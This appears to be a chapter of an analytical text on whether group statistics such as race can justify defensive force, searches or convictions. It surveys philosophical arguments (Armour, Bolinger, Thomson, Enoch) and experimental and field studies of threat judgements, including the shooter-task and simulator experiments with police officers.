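A risk can be twelve times as high as another and still be very small. Armour imagines a white drawer with one red marble and 999 green ones, and a black drawer with twelve red and 988 green. A marble from the black drawer is still almost 99% likely to be green. The philosopher Michael Levin argued that a lone jogger at night should fear a young Black man on the track, because one Black man in four goes to prison for a felony at some point. Levin thought the jogger could trust a white man, for whom the figure was 2% to 3.5%. But many felonies involve no violence, and in 1994 police arrested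 only 1.86% of Black men for violent crimes. That is lower than the figure Levin accepted for white men, so by his standard the jogger could trust the Black man too.

That is a reply to anyone who would shoot because of race alone. The woman in the lobby would say that race was one clue among several, and a ratio of twelve could then matter a great deal. Suppose the late hour and the hand inside the coat would give a white man a 4% chance of being a robber, or odds of 1 to 24. Multiplying those odds by twelve gives 1 to 2, or a 33% chance.

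But her multiplication is valid only if the ratio is still twelve among men who walk into bank lobbies at night and reach into their coats, and she has no figures for them. Police bias in choosing whom to arrest also inflates the national ratio. Armour adds that race partly stands in for poverty, so someone who has already allowed for a poor neighbourhood counts poverty twice by adding race. Armour concedes that this point matters less in the lobby, which is in a wealthy district.

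Armour's main objection would hold even if the figures were right. Evidence can make a belief rational even when acting on it would be unreasonable because a mistake would do so much harm. Armour imagines having chained up a bad-tempered Rottweiler three hours ago. Believing that the dog is still chained is reason enough to go to bed, when the worst outcome is a fouled lawn chair, but not to let a baby niece play in the yard. Ira Glasser of the American Civil Liberties Union described a pregnant Black woman who was waiting in Times Square at about 11 p.m. while her husband fetched their car. Police arrested her for loitering for the purpose of prostitution and strip-searched her. Even if a woman alone there at that hour was more likely than most to be a prostitute, that did not come close to justifying the arrest and strip search.

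This is the idea behind the action threshold. Armour (2005), in *Toward a Tort-Based Theory of Civil Rights, Civil Liberties, and Racial Justice*, expresses it in terms of accident law. Under that law, a person is at fault for skipping a precaution if its burden is lower than the probability of an injury multiplied by the injury's severity. In the lobby, the precaution is to wait slightly longer before shooting. Its burden is the extra danger to the woman if the man is a robber, and the injury is the death of an innocent man.

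Armour also describes the harm of false alarms more fully. If 2% of such men were robbers, and fifty women in fifty lobbies each shot one, 49 of the dead would be innocent. Counting the reaching hand as evidence would make the true proportion less lopsided, but false alarms also harm people who are never shot. Some avoid cash machines, expensive shops and white neighbourhoods. A Black law professor told Armour that men had twice mistaken her for a prostitute, once while she waited at a hotel entrance. She now avoids meeting people in hotels, and if she has to, she arrives late so she won't be standing there alone. Armour asks defenders only to wait as long for a Black man as they would for a white one. The public already accepts added danger for much less important reasons, as when it raises a speed limit.

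### Bolinger on demographic statistics

Some moral theories hold that a defender who harms a harmless stranger does not wrong him if her evidence made an attack likely enough. It might follow that crime statistics can weaken a man's right not to be harmed, because of what other members of his group have done. In *Demographic statistics in defensive decisions*, Bolinger (2019) argues that this doesn't follow.

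Outside a war zone, hardly any strangers are about to attack, so the initial estimate that Alan is an aggressor should be far below 50%. A crude version of the argument starts at 50%, so that any statistic against his group makes him more likely than not to be an aggressor. Bolinger also thinks that even a 50% chance would not be enough to justify killing him, because killing an innocent person is harder to justify than allowing a death. Suppose a villain locks a woman in a room with Alan. If both are alive in five minutes, the villain will toss a coin to decide whether to kill her. Bolinger thinks she may not kill Alan to escape that 50% risk, even if she is 60% sure that he arranged the situation.

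A better version uses the statistic only to decide cases that are already close on the other evidence. Bolinger raises several objections to this version.

The defender must first justify her choice of group, because Alan belongs to countless groups with different rates of violence. You and ninety-nine assassins form a group that is at least 99% murderers, but this is no evidence against you. Bolinger therefore asks for a reason to connect membership with choosing violence. For example, the members' biology might make violence hard to resist, violent people might choose to join, or the group might press its members to be violent. Bolinger finds no such reason for race. There may be one for sex, since some forms of aggression are part of how boys learn to be men, and there is a clear one for violent gangs.

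Even when a group is relevant, the probability that any one member is a threat is usually tiny. Men committed about 79% of violent crimes in the United States in 2015. But even if a different man had committed each of those crimes, only 0.6% of American men would have been violent that year.

The statistic must also add something to what the defender already knows. Suppose a fleet consists of nine very safe minivans and a motorcycle. The fact that 90% of the fleet is very safe is no reason to think this motorcycle is safer than any other. In the same way, a defender who has noticed Alan's walk, his clothes and the time of night may learn nothing more from his group's crime rate. The usual figures also count people with any past arrest for assault, but she needs to know whether Alan is attacking her now, and even a hitman is harmless in most of his encounters.

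Even if a statistic overcame these objections, the more strongly it counted against members of the group, the more often harmless members would suffer from mistakes. Bolinger expects this added wrong to match or outweigh the added probability. Finally, Alan controls neither his membership nor the group's crime rate, and Bolinger holds that facts he doesn't control are the wrong kind to decide whether he keeps his right not to be harmed.

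Together these steps rule out race, sex or age as a justification for defensive force, whether alone or as the deciding factor alongside other evidence. Bolinger is less sure that Alan can complain if somebody merely becomes a little warier of him.

The demand for an explanation seems too strict, because a correlation can predict well even when nobody knows why it holds. Membership in the group of assassins is misleading evidence only because whoever assembled the group included you for a different reason from the rest. Bolinger also gives no way to measure the added wrong against the added probability, so the claim that they at least balance is a guess. The argument from control is stronger because it doesn't depend on any figures. But Bolinger concedes that if Alan's own choices matter this much, there is some reason to prefer a theory on which his rights don't depend on the defender's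 evidence.

### The prison yard

Much of the argument so far relies on low probabilities, but a well-known puzzle raises a similar problem with a high one. In a prison yard, 99 of a hundred prisoners attack a guard and one stands aside. The camera footage is too blurred to identify anybody, and there are no witnesses. Prosecutors pick one prisoner at random and charge him. He is 99% likely to be guilty, yet it seems wrong to convict him on that figure alone. Many people would convict on a good eyewitness account that made guilt only 95% likely, although a mistake would then be five times as likely. Ross, a philosopher of law, notes that psychologists have found the same reluctance to rely on bare statistics outside philosophy. Convicting all hundred would be a blanket rule with 99% accuracy, far higher than any border ban could realistically achieve, but the court would know that one of them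 was innocent.

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, traces the reluctance to a missing causal link. If this prisoner hit the guard, that would explain why a witness remembers seeing him do it. If he was drunk that morning, that might explain why he joined in. The 99% figure has no such connection with him in particular. In one of Thomson's own examples, two men independently fire shotguns at a third, one with 95 pellets and the other with five, and a single pellet kills him. It is 95% likely that the first man fired it. Both men are certainly guilty of attempted murder, but a jury that convicted the first of murder on the basis of that probability would be right only by luck.

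Thomson thinks jurors need evidence that guarantees their verdict is true, or at least need to be sure enough that they have such evidence. Statistics can sometimes meet this requirement. For example, if an employer's workforce has a very different racial mix from the local population, an intention to discriminate might explain both that difference and the rejection of a particular applicant. Thomson admits that it is hard to explain why such a causal link should matter when it doesn't make the verdict more likely to be true.

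Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, offer a different explanation. They call a belief sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. Suppose one person holds a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning and hasn't seen the result. Another has read in a newspaper that their ticket lost, and the chance that it won and the paper misprinted the numbers is also one in a million. Only the newspaper reader seems to know that the ticket lost, because the paper would probably have shown a win. Convicting the prisoner fails the sensitivity test because, if he had stood aside and the others had acted as they did, 98 of the hundred would still have joined the attack and the court would still have convicted him.

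Enoch and colleagues then ask why a court should care about sensitivity. They consider a choice between two legal systems under which your children might live. One convicts only on sensitive evidence, while the other convicts fewer innocent people. They would choose the second, and they think choosing the first would make a fetish of knowledge. So they think sensitivity explains the reluctance but doesn't justify it as a legal policy.

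Their justification is about incentives and adapts the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico's work on character evidence. Suppose a prisoner sees nearly everyone else joining in and knows that courts convict based on how many prisoners took part. He will be punished whatever he does, so he might as well join. If courts require evidence about what he did, he has a reason to stay out. Likewise, a stranger gains nothing by behaving well if a guard will turn him away regardless, as in Coate and Loury's model of workers who don't train.

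All three explanations fit the prison yard case, but they differ on how to treat motive. Suppose one prisoner had a known grudge against the guard. The grudge might have caused him to attack, so Thomson can count it as individual evidence. But he would have had the grudge even if he had stood aside, so it isn't sensitive evidence, and convicting him because of it would give him no reason to hold back. Courts do consider motives, which suggests that Thomson comes closer to what people find acceptable. The incentive argument gives a better reason to care about the difference between individual and statistical evidence, but it applies only where people can foresee how courts will use the figures and adjust their behavior. Where incentives don't matter, Enoch and colleagues see no practical reason to reject statistics that are as accurate as other evidence.

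### The right to be treated as an individual

The prisoner might instead claim a right to be treated as an individual. Munch and Knudsen quote the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who defines this as using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, "statistical or non-statistical". In their example, a college admissions officer discards an application because the applicant's name suggests a group with a high crime rate. The officer fails this test, having barely glanced at the CV. A guard would pass by combining a base rate with a careful interview, but would fail by ignoring a relevant base rate. The court in the prison-yard case also passes, because it has no further evidence to consider. So this version of the right can't explain why the conviction seems wrong.

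Eidelson objects that Lippert-Rasmussen has turned a complaint about a particular kind of disrespect into a general duty to be careful with evidence. Eidelson's alternative in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013) is to respect people's own choices, which doesn't rule out using group statistics either. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, Eidelson argues that inferences from race need not be disrespectful and that respect can even require them. For example, someone who ignores an applicant's race may fail to see how much the applicant had to overcome.

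Sceptics about the distinction between individual and statistical evidence reply that individual evidence is statistical too. If a witness is 70% reliable, about 70 of every 100 identifications like hers are correct, so a court that believes her also relies on a figure about a class. This is Schauer's argument about generalisation again. Ross finds that philosophers have never said clearly what makes evidence statistical.

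Thomson can accept that statistics support every causal claim, including the claim that a witness remembers an attack because it happened. The sceptics are right that individual evidence also depends on statistics and isn't always more accurate. But a reasonably reliable witness would probably not have picked out the prisoner who stood aside, whereas the 99% figure counts against him just as much as against the attackers.

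### Who suffers the false alarms

A policy can make few mistakes and still be unfair if the same people suffer most of them. Suppose the same 10,000 people pass through a gate 200 days a year, nearly all of them harmless, and the guards have time for 500 searches a day. If the guards choose people at random, each person can expect ten searches a year. If they search only members of a suspected group of 1,000, each member can expect 100 searches a year and everyone else none. Both methods produce about the same number of false alarms, and the guards may well catch more hostile people by searching only the group.

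The formula for the action threshold gives every false alarm the same weight, whoever suffers it. This is a mistake if searches do more harm when the same person is searched repeatedly. Suppose a person's first ten searches in a year do 1 unit of harm each, and each further search does 2. Random searches then do 100,000 units of harm a year, and searches of the group do 190,000. Some random searching would spread the burden and make it harder for hostile groups to learn who the guards ignore.

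People other than the guards also notice the group. Bolinger points out that if many people use the same visible trait as a sign of danger, a harmless man may meet the same mistake in a hotel, in a grocery store, on a campus and while hailing a cab. He has to plan his life around all of these mistakes, though each observer may think of theirs as a single small error.

People can also make this mistake when violence isn't at issue. In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Franklin was one of the club's few Black members, while nearly all of its many attendants were Black, so a Black man there was more likely to be an attendant than a member. Gendler remarks that readers who guess Franklin's race from the title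 of his book *From Slavery to Freedom* are reasoning in much the same way. But the woman also overlooked good evidence about Franklin himself, who was wearing a suit while all the attendants wore uniforms.

Bolinger (2018), in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, argues that the woman's mistake was to treat the question as settled. On this view, people may take something for granted if being certain of it would not change what they ought to do. If she had been certain that Franklin was an attendant, handing him the ticket would have been fine. But she was not certain, so she should have asked, because asking would have been very little trouble and a wrong guess would insult someone who had probably been insulted the same way before.

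*Differences That Make a Difference*, a chapter on statistical profiling, likewise accepts that profiling is not wrong in itself. It describes discrimination as a social practice that places unreasonable burdens on people, and concludes that even a statistically sound profile can be objectionable.

### Searching, detaining and killing

The objections apply more strongly to some responses than to others. The low probability that a given member is a threat is nearly enough to rule out killing someone because of group membership. If a defender has to be at least 50% sure before shooting, a group figure of 0.6% or 2% can't justify it. Someone killed by mistake also can't receive an apology or compensation.

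The probability needed to justify a brief search might be well under 1%, and a group's rate could be that high. The guard uses group membership only to decide whom to search. The search then produces evidence about that person, and the guard lets them go if nothing turns up. The prison-yard puzzle concerns verdicts, so it has little bearing on searches. The main objection is that searches burden some groups more than others, and that burden can be heavy because guards carry out so many.

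Detention is harder to classify, because an hour's questioning is much like a search, but someone held for weeks may lose a job or a home. If officials detain a whole group until its members prove their innocence, a harmless member is in the same position as the prisoner who stood aside, because he could have done nothing to avoid it. Release and compensation can repair some of the damage, so detention requires less certainty than killing, but far more than a search.

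Armour holds that the analysis applies equally to shopkeepers and taxi drivers who turn Black customers away. This seems too strong. If a robbery is 1,000 times as bad as turning away a customer, the threshold is about 0.1%. The risk that a given customer will commit a robbery on a given visit is probably lower, but the margin is much narrower than in the bank lobby. The better argument against the shopkeeper is that refusals add up. Being turned away by one shop wastes a few minutes, but someone whom most shops turn away can't take part in ordinary life.

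### Categories that people choose

Bolinger accepts that the jacket of a violent gang may count against the person wearing it. Violent people are more likely to join such a gang, so the jacket is better evidence than race. The wearer also displays it on purpose, which weakens their complaint if they are mistaken for a threat. Bolinger compares the wearer to someone who tells a friend that their car is free on Tuesday when they need it for a job interview. That person can't complain if the friend believes them and borrows it.

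Munch and Knudsen distinguish groups that can act from social classifications, which supports this exception. A group can act if it has something like beliefs and intentions of its own, as an organised gang does. Race is a social classification, so it has no plans for its members to carry out. Munch and Knudsen think it can even be a mistake to treat a person who is acting as a member of a group only as an individual.

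But choice is a matter of degree. A boy may join a gang because refusing would be dangerous, or buy a jacket without knowing what its colours mean. An English football supporter chooses to attend a match but doesn't choose to be English. People can leave a religion, but it would be unreasonable to expect them to leave just to avoid suspicion.

Age is unusual among unchosen traits because nearly everyone passes through the same stages. A rule that makes life harder for eighteen-year-old drivers affects most drivers for a year, while one that does so for a particular race affects its members for life.

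## Experiments on how people and institutions judge threats

Whether people count group membership against a stranger is a separate question from whether they should. In February 1999, four plain-clothes police officers looking for a rape suspect in the Bronx ordered Amadou Diallo, a 22-year-old West African immigrant, not to move. He was unarmed, but when he reached into his pocket they fired 41 shots and killed him. This case alone can't show whether the officers would have shot a white man in the same doorway. Experimenters can test the effect of race by showing many people the same gesture and changing only the race of the person who makes it.

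### The shooter task

Correll, Park and colleagues built a simple video game for *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002). A man appears without warning in a photograph of a park, a station or a street, holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a wallet or a phone. The player has 850 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". Ten Black men and ten white men posed for the pictures. Each appeared twice with a gun and twice without, so half of the targets of each race were armed.

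Shooting an armed man earned 10 points, and sparing an unarmed man earned 5. Shooting an unarmed man lost 20 points, and failing to shoot an armed man lost 40. If a man is armed with probability p, the average score is 10p − 20(1 − p) for shooting and 5(1 − p) − 40p for holding fire. Shooting is therefore better when p is above one-third. This action threshold is the same for every target, and race doesn't predict who is armed in this game, so a player who wanted the highest score would ignore race.

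In the first experiment by Correll and colleagues, a target's race affected how quickly players of a video game decided whether to shoot. The 40 students, nearly all of them white, took 544 milliseconds on average to shoot an armed Black man and 554 to shoot an armed white man. They took 634 milliseconds to decide not to shoot an unarmed Black man and 623 for an unarmed white man. They rarely pressed the wrong button. Correll and colleagues then cut the time limit to 630 milliseconds for another 44 students and paid them by the point. The racial difference now appeared in the students' mistakes instead of their speed.

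| Second experiment | White targets | Black targets |
|---|---|---|
| Armed men not shot, per 20 | 2.46 | 1.48 |
| Unarmed men shot, per 20 | 2.40 | 3.29 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.47 | 2.48 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.03 | −0.24 |

The last two rows come from signal detection analysis, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how ready they are to choose one of them. It assumes that armed men look more threatening than unarmed men on average, but that the threat levels of the two sets of pictures form overlapping bell curves. It also assumes that a player shoots whenever the impression of threat passes some cut-off. Sensitivity is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is how far the cut-off lies from the midpoint between the peaks, and a negative value means a greater readiness to shoot.

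Both numbers follow from two rates, the share of armed men shot (H) and the share of unarmed men shot (FA):

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve. A player who shoots 88.6% of armed men and 10.3% of unarmed men has z-values of 1.205 and −1.265, which give the averages for white targets in the table. The averages for Black targets correspond to shooting about 93% of armed men and 16% of unarmed men. Players could tell a gun from a phone equally well whether the man was white or Black, but they shot on a weaker impression of a gun when he was Black.

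By the same model's rough estimate, an average player began to shoot when the probability that the target was armed reached about 52% for a white target and 36% for a Black one. The points favoured shooting above 33%, so players were close to the best cut-off for Black targets and would have scored more by shooting white men more readily. This doesn't excuse the difference, because half of each group was armed and the same cut-off was best for both.

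In the second experiment, Correll and colleagues left out six pictures that had caused an unusual number of mistakes, some because of misleading details such as a stripe on a man's shorts that could pass for a gun. With those pictures included, the difference in mistaken shootings of unarmed men was no longer statistically significant.

In a third experiment, with 45 students, Correll and colleagues looked for the source of the bias. Students who admitted to more prejudice did not show more bias in the game. The bias was stronger among those who thought American culture portrays Black people as violent, whether or not they agreed, and among those who had more contact with Black people. In a fourth experiment, the researchers took laptops to bus stations and malls in Denver and found about the same bias in 25 Black and 21 white adults. Samples this small could easily hide a moderate difference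 between the two groups, but the result makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to white hostility.

Later work supports a small average effect. Mekawi and Bresin (2015) combined 42 studies in *Is the Evidence from Racial Bias Shooting Task Studies a Smoking Gun?* The criterion for shooting was 0.19 standard deviations lower for Black targets. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 0.37, so the true difference could be close to zero. The differences in speed were similarly small but more certain, at 0.13 for armed men and 0.11 for unarmed men. In states with permissive gun laws, players also shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men.

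### Police officers in the same task

Correll, Park and colleagues (2007), in *Across the Thin Blue Line*, gave the shooting game to police officers, who, unlike students, have practised deciding when to shoot. The players were 124 Denver officers, 113 officers from 14 states who were attending a training seminar, and 127 civilians recruited at Denver's motor vehicle offices. When the man on screen was Black rather than white, all three groups were quicker to shoot if he was armed and slower to hold fire if he wasn't. But the officers distinguished guns from other objects better than the civilians did, and race had less effect on whether they shot.

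| Criterion (c) | White targets | Black targets |
|---|---|---|
| Denver civilians | −0.026 | −0.087 |
| Denver officers | 0.006 | −0.032 |
| Officers from 14 states | 0.009 | 0.014 |

The difference between the rows is less certain than it looks, because an overall test did not show that the racial gap differed between the three groups, even though only the civilians' gap was statistically significant. A second experiment, with a shorter time limit, again found a racial gap among 45 civilians and none among 31 officers.

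Correll and colleagues suspected that training made the difference, so they had 58 students play two rounds on one day and two more 48 hours later. The bias in the criterion disappeared in the second round, came back at the start of the next session and disappeared again. The bias in speed never changed. The effect of fifteen minutes of practice evidently didn't last 48 hours, though this doesn't rule out a lasting effect from an academy's 72 hours of weapons training.

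German officers did not show the same advantage. Stelter, Essien and colleagues (2026), in *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups*, ran a version with Arab and white targets and registered their hypotheses in advance. The 208 officers and 237 civilians were both more inclined to report a weapon when the target was Arab, by about the same amount. The bias mostly took the form of missing armed white men, since both groups made more mistakes about them than about armed Arab men, with no clear difference for unarmed men. It was spread across the officers rather than confined to a few. Both samples were volunteers who played online, the officers recruited from police networks in southern Germany and the civilians from a distance-learning university, so neither represents the country.

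### Realistic simulators

In *The Reverse Racism Effect*, James, James and Vila (2016) object to experiments that show participants a still picture and have them press a button labelled "don't shoot" to hold fire. They argue that an officer on the street holds fire by doing nothing, and can also judge a person's words and movements. They put 80 patrol officers from Spokane, Washington, in front of life-size films with a handgun converted to fire infrared light. The officers talked to the people on the screen until a suspect pulled out a gun or something harmless, such as a wallet.

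Instead, the officers shot unarmed white suspects more often, in 54 of 387 scenarios (14%), compared with 2 of 274 (1%) for unarmed Black suspects. They also took about a fifth of a second longer to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white ones. Yet 96% of the officers linked Black faces with weapons in a separate test of quick associations, and their scores on that test did not predict whom they shot. James and colleagues think officers hesitated because they feared the consequences of shooting a Black suspect. The officers may also have wanted to look unbiased to the researchers, although nobody had told them that race was being studied. Or the white actors may have looked more dangerous, since the films for the two races were matched but not identical.

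Pleskac, Cesario and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger simulator experiment with 659 Milwaukee officers, reported in *Modeling police officers' deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator*. The setting and the suspect's behaviour mattered more than race, but officers mistakenly shot unarmed Black suspects more often than unarmed white ones when the suspects were calm. They did not do so when the suspects were antagonistic. *Pleskac, Cesario, Johnson, & Gagnon (2025) find Evidence of Racial Bias* (2025), a critical blog post from Replication Index, puts the ratio for calm suspects at about 1.5, with an interval from roughly 1 to 2.

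Pleskac and colleagues write in *Supplemental Materials for Modeling Police Officers' Deadly Force Decisions* that they had not expected this pattern. They estimated that a repeat of the experiment would have about an 81% chance of finding it again. But a repeat with the same films would also reproduce the films' faults. In each of the eight settings, one Black actor and one white actor played the calm suspect. If a few of the Black actors happened to reach for their wallets more abruptly than the white actors, the result would look like an effect of race. Pleskac and colleagues suggest that suspects' behavior in particular scenarios may explain part of the pattern.

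The Milwaukee experiment also supports a different account of how race affects the decision to shoot. Pleskac and colleagues used a model in which evidence accumulates until there is enough to shoot. A person can begin closer to that point, which resembles a lower criterion, or can gather evidence for a gun faster once the object comes into view. Race affected how fast officers gathered evidence but not how close to shooting they began. Officers reached for their own guns equally often and equally early whatever the suspect's race. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* had already applied this kind of model to the button task.

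If race makes people readier to shoot before they see anything, training could aim at the same threshold for shooting suspects of any race. If race instead alters how they read a half-visible object, a clearer view or a little more time would help more. Eye-movement research somewhat supports the advice to look at the hands. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a 2026 review of 15 studies, reports that accurate decisions were consistently associated with well-directed attention. In one of those studies, elite officers who correctly shot an armed suspect increased the share of their gaze on the object in the suspect's hand from 18% to 71%. This is a correlation, so better officers may simply be better at both directing their attention and deciding whether to shoot.

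None of these experiments measures how often race leads to a real shooting. In *What can experimental studies of bias tell us about real-world group disparities?* (2022), Cesario, a co-author of the Milwaukee study, argues that such experiments leave out too much of what happens before and during a real encounter. In the button task, for instance, men of both races are armed equally often and just stand there. This design works well for testing whether race can affect a decision, but poorly for estimating the size of that effect in real encounters.

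### Threat cues and self-defence

In the shooter task, points set the stakes, whereas Qiao, Baucum and John asked people to set the stakes for themselves. They recruited 235 American adults online, and each read four short stories in which a stranger approached or followed them in a parking garage, at a cash machine, on a neighbourhood street or on the way to a hotel. The researchers varied the neighbourhood's crime rate, which served as the base rate, and a cue about the stranger. For example, the garage either had other cars that the stranger might be walking to or had none. Participants estimated the chance of an imminent attack from 0 to 100% and said whether they would act first.

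Both the crime rate and the cue raised participants' estimates. The share who said they would use force was 22.9% with the weaker cue and 36.6% with the stronger one. It is less clear whether the crime rate also changed what they would do, because Qiao and colleagues' research poster lists an effect in its conclusions but no significant effect in its results panel.

Participants became willing to act at an estimated probability between 64% and 74%, depending on the story. In the formula for the action threshold, this range means that a false alarm is about two to three times as bad as a miss. That would make sense for the neighbourhood story, where the force was a blow with a steel object. It is surprising for the other three, which involved milder force, such as pepper spray, a shove to the ground or a small thrown rock. A person who valued their own safety as highly as the stranger's would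 use pepper spray at a probability well below 50%. Some participants may have thought of options the stories didn't offer, such as walking away. It is also easier to show restraint on a questionnaire than in a real encounter.

The probability threshold for justifying force was lower when the crime rate and the cue both suggested danger. It shouldn't have been, because a probability of attack already includes everything the observer knows about the area and the stranger. If a 60% chance of attack isn't enough to justify force in a safe neighbourhood, it isn't enough in a dangerous one either, unless the likely harm is different. People seem to have counted the same evidence twice, once in judging the danger and again in deciding whether force was justified. But they gave only one rating per story, so the pattern could also come from careless use of the percentage scale.

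The threshold was also lower in the hotel story, where the force used was a small rock. This does fit the formula, because a false alarm does less harm if the response is mild.

### Striking first in the laboratory

In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) tried to make people afraid of being attacked, which a questionnaire can't do. They used a game that resembles Schelling's problem of the householder and the burglar. Two players each have some money and a red button. Pressing the button costs the attacker a little and the other player a lot. If neither presses, both keep their money, so the only good reason to press is fear that the other player will press first.

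*Preemptive striking in individual and group conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) gives the numbers from the original experiment. Only one of 26 players attacked when the opponent had no attack button, but nearly half attacked when both players had one. The first figure estimates how many players attack out of hostility alone, and the second shows how many will attack a stranger who is probably harmless.

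The result gives Schelling's argument some experimental support. In the earlier example of the striking game, with 5% of players hostile, either nearly everyone waited or everyone struck. The laboratory players ended up in between, perhaps because strangers who play once have no way to settle on the same expectation. One attack in 26 is an imprecise estimate of spite, and the true rate could be almost a fifth, but that is still far below a half.

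Simunovic and colleagues divided players into "minimal" groups, which are based on something trivial, and players attacked members of the other group about as often as members of their own. Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017), in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, found the same with 176 participants, and again found that fear led to attacks and spite did not. These results show that fear can lead to attacks without any prejudice. They don't show that people would treat members of a feared nationality like anybody else, because trivial groups have no history and no reputation for violence.

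### Condemning a judgement and making it

People sometimes use group statistics while disapproving of others who do. Suppose a man and a woman wearing scrubs leave a ward in a hospital where 70% of the male staff and 30% of the female staff are surgeons. If scrubs are three times as common among surgeons as among other staff, the man is about 88% likely to be a surgeon and the woman about 56%. Someone who says the man is more likely to be a surgeon is right, but many listeners will think less of them for saying so.

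*People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others* reports experiments in which two people from different groups behave identically. Participants thought somebody who judged the two differently was less moral and less intelligent. They shared less money with that person, and some gave up their own money to punish that person. But when participants judged the two people themselves, they made the same unequal judgement.

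The experiments suggest that the two responses could be reconciled if people are attending to different base rates. Someone who thinks about all the hospital's staff will judge the man more likely to be a surgeon. Someone who thinks only about people who come out of that ward in scrubs may believe that men and women there are equally likely to be surgeons, and will see the unequal judgement as a mistake. The two people differ over which group to choose, which is the question Bolinger raises.

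Hypocrisy is another explanation, but the participants' condemnation could be reasonable even if their own estimates were the same, because a remark to colleagues might harm the woman in a way that a private guess does not. The experiments suggest that officials will give unreliable answers when asked whether they use group membership. A guard who sincerely condemns profiling may still be doing it, so a supervisor would learn more from a record of whom the guard stopped.

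### Testing stories instead of looking for signs

Ormerod and Dando (2015), in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, compared two ways of interviewing passengers in a randomised trial at international airports. They sent mock passengers with false cover stories through security among the real ones, and the agents didn't know who was who. Some agents looked for general signs of deceit, such as nervousness and avoiding eye contact. The others held a short, friendly conversation that Ormerod and Dando had designed to test the passenger's own story. An agent might ask somebody who claimed to work in a particular town about their journey to work, which an honest passenger can describe easily and a liar has to invent. The questions depend on the earlier answers, so a group can't rehearse all the answers in advance.

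The agents who tested passengers' stories caught 66% of the mock passengers, while those who looked for suspicious signs caught fewer than 5%. Both methods assess passengers one at a time, so the trial compares two kinds of individual assessment. It is strong evidence against the kind that relies on a nervous manner. Passengers may be nervous at an airport for many innocent reasons, but there are few innocent reasons for not knowing the place where they claim to work.

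A likelihood ratio depends on the false-alarm rate as well as the catch rate. If each method also flagged 3% of honest passengers, a flag from the conversation would have a likelihood ratio of 22, while a flag from the list of signs would have a ratio below 1.7, which is of little use. But even with a ratio of 22, if one passenger in a million were an attacker, only about one flagged passenger in 45,000 would be. That could justify a closer search, but not refusing someone a flight.

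The mock passengers were also lying about who they were and why they were travelling, and the conversation was designed to catch such lies. A real attacker could tell the truth about nearly everything except the attack. The method would also pick out harmless people with something else to hide, such as a passenger on the way to meet a lover. A test by people who had not designed the method would be more convincing.

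### Reviewing pupils' threats one at a time

Many American schools have had "zero tolerance" rules requiring them to suspend or expel any pupil who threatens violence, whatever the pupil meant. The Virginia Student Threat Assessment Guidelines replace this with individual review. A team that usually includes the principal, a counsellor or psychologist and a police officer interviews the pupil and any witnesses. If the threat was a joke or a burst of anger, the team can settle it with an explanation and an apology. If the pupil seems to intend real harm, the team warns the likely victim and takes steps to protect them. The most serious cases lead to a mental health assessment and a police investigation.

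In a randomised trial published in 2012, Cornell, Allen and Fan assigned 40 schools either to use the guidelines or to carry on as before, and followed 201 pupils who had made threats. Compared with pupils in the other schools, those in schools that used the guidelines had about four times the odds of receiving counselling and about two and a half times the odds of a meeting with their parents. They had about a third of the odds of a long suspension and about an eighth of the odds of a transfer to a different school.

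Randomising whole schools makes it unlikely that the two groups differed much at the start, but they may still have counted different things as threats. A trained team might record a muttered remark that another school would ignore, and a larger share of mild cases would by itself lower the suspension rate. The other schools also followed their usual practice, which was not necessarily a strict blanket rule. The trial therefore compares a trained team using a set procedure with ordinary discipline, and doesn't show how much of the benefit came from examining each case.

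Fewer suspensions do not by themselves show that the teams were better at detecting dangerous pupils, because a school that ignored every threat would also suspend nobody. To measure detection, researchers would need to know which pupils would have carried out their threats, and such pupils are very rare. If one threat in a thousand led to a serious attack, a group of 201 threats would contain no such case about 82% of the time. A trial of this size could find a large fall in the harm from false alarms but had almost no chance of finding a change in how many dangerous pupils were missed.

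The increase in counselling may also reduce misses. In the worked example at the gate, the threshold for excluding someone was 4.8%. If a counselling session does a tenth as much harm to a harmless pupil as exclusion, and prevents attacks equally well, the threshold falls to about 0.5%. A school could then respond to many pupils it could not justify suspending. The trial did not measure whether counselling prevents attacks, so how far the threshold falls is unknown.

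## Records of prediction and screening in use

Courts, hospitals and police forces have judged far more people than any experiment could, and have recorded what happened next. These records are incomplete, because an official who detains or excludes somebody never learns what that person would have done otherwise.

### Experts and formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which experts and formulas had tried to predict the same outcome, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. The formula did at least as well in almost all of them. In 1996 Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 of them and the expert in 8, with little difference in the other 64. When Grove and other colleagues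 analysed the same studies more closely in 2000, formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, however experienced the experts were. Formulas were also modestly more accurate in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which combines 67 studies of mental health practitioners.

Experts are often good at collecting facts but worse at combining them, partly because they weigh the same fact differently from one case to the next. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted a separate simple formula to the judgements of each of 29 clinicians who had diagnosed patients from personality tests. Most of the formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, because they applied each clinician's usual weights every time.

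In the analysis from 2000, the experts fell further behind the formula when they had interview material. This counts against relying on conversations like the one at Orlando, but no formula was available there. A formula needs many past cases with known outcomes, which parole boards have, but nobody has records of enough hijackers to build one.

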